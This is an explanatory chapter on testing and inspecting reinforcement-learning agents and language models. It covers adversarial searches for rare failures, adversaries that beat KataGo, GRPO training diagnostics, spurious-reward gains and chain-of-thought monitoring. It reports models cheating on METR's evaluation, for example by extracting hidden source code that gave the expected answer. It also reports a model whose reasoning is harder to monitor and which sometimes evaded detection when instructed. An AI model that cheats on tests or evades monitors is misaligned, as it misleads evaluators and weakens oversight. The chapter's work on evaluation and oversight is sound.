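Moving the coin exposed a common failure, but some failures are so rare that random testing misses them. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid for just under 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. In the median case, the trained agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. At that rate, even 300,000 random test episodes have a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

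To find failures faster, they trained a network to predict the probability of failure from each start. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. Their search draws many random starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The median search took 33 episodes for the humanoid. For a simulated racing car it took 5, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The humanoid search was 61 times as fast as random testing, including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor.

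A search for the worst cases exaggerates the failure rate unless the engineer corrects for how she chose them. Suppose 1% of mazes have a red door, and the robot fails in 10% of those and in 0.01% of the rest. Its true failure rate is about 0.11%. If she uses red-door mazes for half of her 1,000 tests, she should see about 50 failures, or 5%. To correct this, she weights each result by

W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

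where p is the normal probability of the start and q is its probability in the test. Failures at red doors then count 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 each, other failures count 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 each, and the weighted rate is again 0.11% on average. Its variance is about a fifth of that from 1,000 random tests. Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when q is proportional to p√f, which here means using red-door mazes for about a quarter of the tests.

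On the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. The method relies on early failures resembling later ones. If the final agent fails in a new way that the predictor rates as safe, the search may miss it and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. The search also uses only starting conditions from the normal range, so it would never have moved the coin in CoinRun.

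Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play, then adjusted the generator's internal variables until its picture produced a chosen response from the agent, such as a high value for one action. In Seaquest, a submarine game, many pictures that led the agent to give an action a high value showed the oxygen nearly gone, even when the action was not rising to the surface. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and in ordinary rollouts it did mostly die of suffocation.

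In a driving simulator where pedestrians always crossed carefully, generated pictures with low predicted returns never showed the car about to hit anyone. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent did not treat pedestrians as a danger. When they tested the agent with pedestrians who looked at their phones while crossing, the car ran them over. The pictures alone were weak evidence, because a generator trained on careful pedestrians may be unable to produce pictures of careless ones.

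A simulator can't continue from these pictures because they are not states. They may also lose details the agents need. When the agents played from the generator's reconstructions of real frames, the average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment, so a tester can look for failures by training a new opponent. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. When planning its moves, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

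The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues defended KataGo against this attack, a new adversary learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The new adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Human experts have used the same strategy to beat KataGo.

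Ordinary matches reveal little of this weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs to KataGo. The developer had already made the first by adding positions from known attacks to KataGo's training games. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table shows how newly trained opponents fared against the first two repairs.

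| Repair | Positions KataGo examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The repaired programs usually beat the opponents they had trained against, so testing them only against the old attacks would have made the repairs look successful. The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones, while the other three opponents used variants of the ring attack. The transformer version also lost to the ring attack, so the convolutional design was not the cause of the weakness. This matters for current versions because the KataGo project reported in September 2026 that its public training run was using new transformer models.

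Recent work extends such tests to other games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of an agent's available actions. Across variants of a small poker game, its advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a variant with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, and longer training did not help the attacked agents recover. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), StarCraft II agents retrained against three adversarial agents did not converge and played worse even without an attack. By contrast, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training attackers and defenders together made language models more robust on held-out tests.

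### Unrealistic tests and systems without a reset

A failure matters less if the situation that caused it could never occur. Taking away some of an agent's actions partway through a task is a realistic test for a robot, which may lose the use of a motor, but not for a poker player, whose legal moves don't disappear mid-game. The KataGo adversaries avoid this objection because they only make legal moves. For the maze robot, the engineer can check whether some sequence of actions from a normal start leads to the altered state.

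A simulator may also differ from the physical world. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the short cut might succeed only 70% of the time, and more simulated rollouts would only estimate the simulator's success rate more precisely. The standard error of 3 points doesn't include this difference. The engineer can repeat the comparison at several plausible levels of friction. If the dry route is better at all of them, her conclusion doesn't depend on the exact friction.

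Nobody can restore the exact state of a physical robot or a busy road. An engineer can return the robot to a marked spot, but its battery runs down and its wheels wear. Trying the two routes in random order stops these changes from favouring one of them. Rare failures are even harder to test for. Uesato and colleagues use the example of a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles. A car that crashes exactly that often still has a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a crash, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million crash-free miles.

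Logs can sometimes replace a reset if the policy chooses actions at random. When the robot has the same observation and memory on several occasions but turns left on some and right on others, the choice is due to chance, so comparing the returns after each turn works like a small randomised experiment. Exact matches are rare with camera images, so the engineer has to group similar situations and account for the recorded action probabilities. The log contains no evidence about a turn the robot never took.

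## Inspecting language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model working on a maths problem is easier to rewind than a physical robot, because its state is just the text so far. An engineer can copy the first half of an answer, let the model finish it 100 times and count how often the result is right. Language models are harder to inspect in another way, because they can already do a lot before reinforcement learning starts.

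### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then treats this pretrained model as a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose actions are tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

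According to Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, the most common algorithm for reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but has no value network. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the false starts in a right answer get as much credit as its key step. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

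Some assumptions of supervised inspection hold again in this set-up, but most of those fail when the agent uses tools such as a web browser or a command line.

| Premise | Maths problem with a checked answer | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| The data are fixed | The prompts are, but the model's answers are not | What the agent sees also depends on its earlier commands |
| The loss measures the goal | No | No |
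| The input is complete | Yes | Files and web pages stay hidden until the agent opens them |
| Each example has a known answer | For the result, but not for each token | Only if a program can check the finished work |
| A repeated run gives nearly the same result | No, because the model samples its answers | No, and websites may change too |

Rewinding an agent with tools also means restoring its files and running programs, not just its text.

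### Reward, length, entropy and divergence

In RLVR, the average reward on a fixed set of prompts is the model's accuracy on them. But the average doesn't show how much the model can still learn. An average of 0.5 could mean the model solves every problem half the time, or it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. In the second case, every GRPO advantage is zero. The engineer should therefore also plot the share of prompts whose sampled answers include both right and wrong ones.

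In RLHF, the reward is another network's estimate, and the policy may learn to exploit errors in that estimate. *Appendix A*, a debugging guide by walkinglabs, recommends suspecting such exploitation when the reward rises, answers become longer or more repetitive, and independent scores do not improve. Its sample code uses rule-of-thumb limits to flag answers that are more than twice the baseline length, or that have a reward above 0.9 and a human score below 0.4.

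Answers can also grow longer because of the training formula. The version of GRPO in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so training discourages each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. The version in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) omits this division. An engineer who sees answers growing should check which version her program uses and plot the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

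Entropy falls when the answers that the model already prefers earn higher rewards than the others. If it collapses, the model gives almost the same answer every time, the rewards within each group of answers are equal, and learning stops. But Chen and colleagues found that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. In a harder setting, lower entropy led to a worse policy.

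A rising accuracy curve can also give no warning that training is about to fail. Without clipping, another model in the same study, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

Engineers also track the KL divergence from the starting model, and many training programs penalise it so that the model doesn't lose its general language ability. This divergence can grow even when the divergence between successive policies, described earlier, stays small at every update. Averaging over tokens can hide important changes. For example, a model might decide at one token whether to solve a problem with Python code, and training might raise the probability of code from 65% to 95%. The model then uses a different method for almost a third of its answers, but that token's contribution to the divergence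 falls from 0.26 to 0.00026 when averaged over 1,000 tokens.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Large training systems often use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs may give slightly different probabilities for the same token, for example because they round numbers differently. PPO's probability ratio is then not exactly 1 before the first update. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher for every token, the ratio for a whole answer of 1,000 tokens is 1.001^1000, or about 2.7.

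Before any update, the trainer should assign nearly the same probabilities to generated tokens as the system that generated them. An engineer can test this by generating some answers, scoring the same tokens with the trainer, and comparing the two sets of probabilities. Large or systematic differences point to a fault.

Old data can cause similar symptoms. Agent tasks may take so long that the trainer updates the policy several times before a rollout arrives. The policy version in the log shows which rollouts are out of date. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* lists stale caches and wrong masking among the silent mistakes that are hardest to find. A masking mistake could train an agent on a tool's output as though the agent had written it. The language-model probes described earlier can expose some of these faults with little compute.

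### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a rising score may have little to do with the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps using five kinds of reward, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
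| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards would teach the maze robot nothing, because it starts with no useful habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with the useful habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

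To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model start every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally write code for these problems, by 21.6 points. Random and other uninformative rewards also mostly failed to improve models outside the Qwen family.

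### Why random rewards helped

With random rewards, the average advantage is zero whatever the model writes, so something else must favour particular answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the limit for a token with a probability of 0.5 is 0.6. Clipping therefore tends to favour whatever the model already does often. In their tests, runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain, though results varied greatly between seeds.

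Chen and colleagues found the opposite. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation compares average sizes, so it does not settle whether clipping matters. The signal from random rewards varies in direction and largely cancels out, whereas a consistent bias adds up. At a ratio of 17, averaging about 300 independent answers would reduce the noise to the size of the bias. Since runs without clipping vary so much, the two groups' results may also differ partly by chance.

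Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen had memorised MATH-500. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, but random rewards did not. This supports the memorisation explanation but doesn't rule out the others, because the arithmetic task also used a graded reward for nearly correct answers, and the model may have had no better habit, such as writing Python, for random rewards to strengthen.

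Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because these rewards also helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B and failed to help a smaller Qwen model that may have memorised the test. They suggest that strong models benefit more because most of their answers are already right. But they also report signs that both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B had seen MATH-500, so memorisation could still explain its gains.

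Part of the gain may also come from measuring the models' initial performance poorly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for understating the models' abilities before training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which wraps each question in a fixed format, substantially lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the *Spurious Rewards* project, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score before training by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

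Better formatting, more Python code and recalled answers can all contribute to the same gain. The model could do all of these before reinforcement learning, so none requires learning new mathematics.

### A control run with meaningless rewards

An engineer who wants to know whether the model learned anything from her reward should repeat the training with random rewards, keeping the model, prompts, settings and number of steps the same. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and training it with random rewards raised the score by 21.4, so only 7.7 points of the gain depended on the reward being informative. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the gains were 15.3 and 10.2 points, a difference of 5.1 points, or about one and a half of the 30 problems.

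Subtracting the random-reward control gives only an approximate measure of what the model learned, because a correct reward may also improve formatting faster than a random one. The control also needs several seeds, since random rewards can raise or lower accuracy. The engineer should compare both runs with the untrained model under its best simple prompt, and test all three on problems written after the model's pretraining. It also helps to repeat the experiment on a second model family. When Shao and colleagues tried two published training methods on other models, the methods that had worked well on Qwen often brought no gain.

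### Comparing the network before and after training

A pretrained language model already has useful features before reinforcement learning, so an engineer can pass the same text through the versions from before and after training to see which features changed. Comparing a maze robot's network before and after training reveals little about how its abilities changed, because the network starts with random weights.

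Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is

exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | earlier text) )

for a text of T tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and lower values mean the text is less surprising. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell during training while that of the full text rose. On LiveMathBench, both stayed high. For Llama, both rose. This pattern suggests that training made memorised answers easier to retrieve and made the model slightly worse at predicting the problems themselves.

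To locate the change, the researchers ran the original model and replaced its activations at one layer with those from the trained model. If the original model then gives the right answer, the inserted activations carry enough information to produce it. The replacement worked well up to layers 18 to 20 and much less well from layer 21. Replacing the outputs of the MLPs (which process each token position separately) worked better than replacing those of the attention heads (which move information between positions). Llama showed no similar pattern.

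Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of stored answers. They also report that scaling selected MLP units can strengthen or weaken the effect, which is better evidence than the location alone. They attribute the drop at layer 21 to training, which changed the form of the activations there so that the original model's remaining layers could no longer use them. The drop therefore doesn't show that later layers are unimportant. They also count problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have solved some of these because it switched to Python, so the selected units may not be specific to memory.

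Comparing the models' outputs takes fewer resources. Wu and colleagues measured how much the answers before and after training overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on new arithmetic problems. They interpret the high overlap as a sign of memorisation, but answers to some kinds of problem may also be easier to reword than others.

### Reading transcripts

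Counting Python answers only required searching for the word "python" in each transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did. Most questions about behaviour are harder to answer. To find out whether an agent cheats, for example, someone has to read its commands and understand the task.

walkinglabs recommends reading answers with high rewards, answers with low rewards and a random selection. Exploitation of the reward is most likely to show up in the high-reward answers. Attribution scores, described earlier, offer another way to choose rollouts to read.

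Because people can read only a small share of the transcripts, engineers often use another language model to classify the rest. Its error rates matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 2% of 10,000 transcripts, and the classifier catches 90% of these cases but also flags 5% of honest transcripts. It flags 180 real cases and 490 false ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. The raw rate of 6.7% is more than three times the true one. If the engineer knows both error rates, she can correct it:

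true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 2%.

A researcher who uses a classifier to flag cheating in a model's transcripts has to measure the classifier's error rates by hand, on random samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts. Reading only the flagged ones would leave out the cases the classifier missed. Even if a sample of 200 unflagged transcripts contains no cheating, the rate among all unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Two people should label some of the same transcripts independently, because they may disagree about what counts as cheating. The error rates can also change as training changes how the model writes, so the researcher needs new samples from later checkpoints.

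### A score that depends on its logs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). But the model often cheated by METR's definition, which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

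| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same runs. A table of only passes and failures would have given the highest figure, because it would record successful cheating as a solution. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of these tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

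The two lower estimates also depend on how well METR detects cheating. Any case it missed counts as a success in both, so the true figure under the strictest rule could be below 11.3 hours. METR's post does not give an error rate for its detection.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out a chain of thought before their final answer. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the reward doesn't require this text to be an accurate record of how the model reached the answer, even though it looks like one. An accurate record would make inspection much easier than with the maze robot.

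Both studies of Qwen contain clear counterexamples. In one transcript from Shao and colleagues, the model writes a program to calculate a distance, followed by its "output", 10.816653826391969. The number is correct, but the model had no means of running the program. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen only part of a problem, it could still write a coherent derivation leading to the right answer. A reader would think the derivation produced the answer, but the model had probably memorized both.

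Written reasoning can still help people catch misbehaviour, even if it is an incomplete record. According to a second-hand summary by Winsome Marketing, OpenAI compared monitors on 13 evaluations and found that reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than looking at actions alone. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought. Training that penalised suspicious reasoning could teach the model to leave it out and misbehave anyway.

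OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra sometimes avoided detection when instructed to in tests. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

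Some researchers worry that future designs will make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it produces any text. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

An engineer can test whether a piece of reasoning affects the model's answer by editing it. If she changes a number in the middle of a calculation and lets the model continue, the final answer should change too. If it doesn't, the model may have got the answer some other way, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. She should repeat the test with many samples and also try harmless changes of wording, because any edit may produce text that the model would not normally write.

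Reduced monitorability also makes counts of flagged transcripts harder to compare. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of tasks, but the monitor catches 80% of cases for the first and only 40% for the second, which reveals less in its reasoning. The second would also get half as many flags. OpenAI's other tests support its view that Astra's behaviour did improve, but the flags alone can't show by how much. Measuring the improvement would require knowing the monitor's detection rate for each model, tested on tasks where misbehaviour is visible in the commands and changed files regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning.
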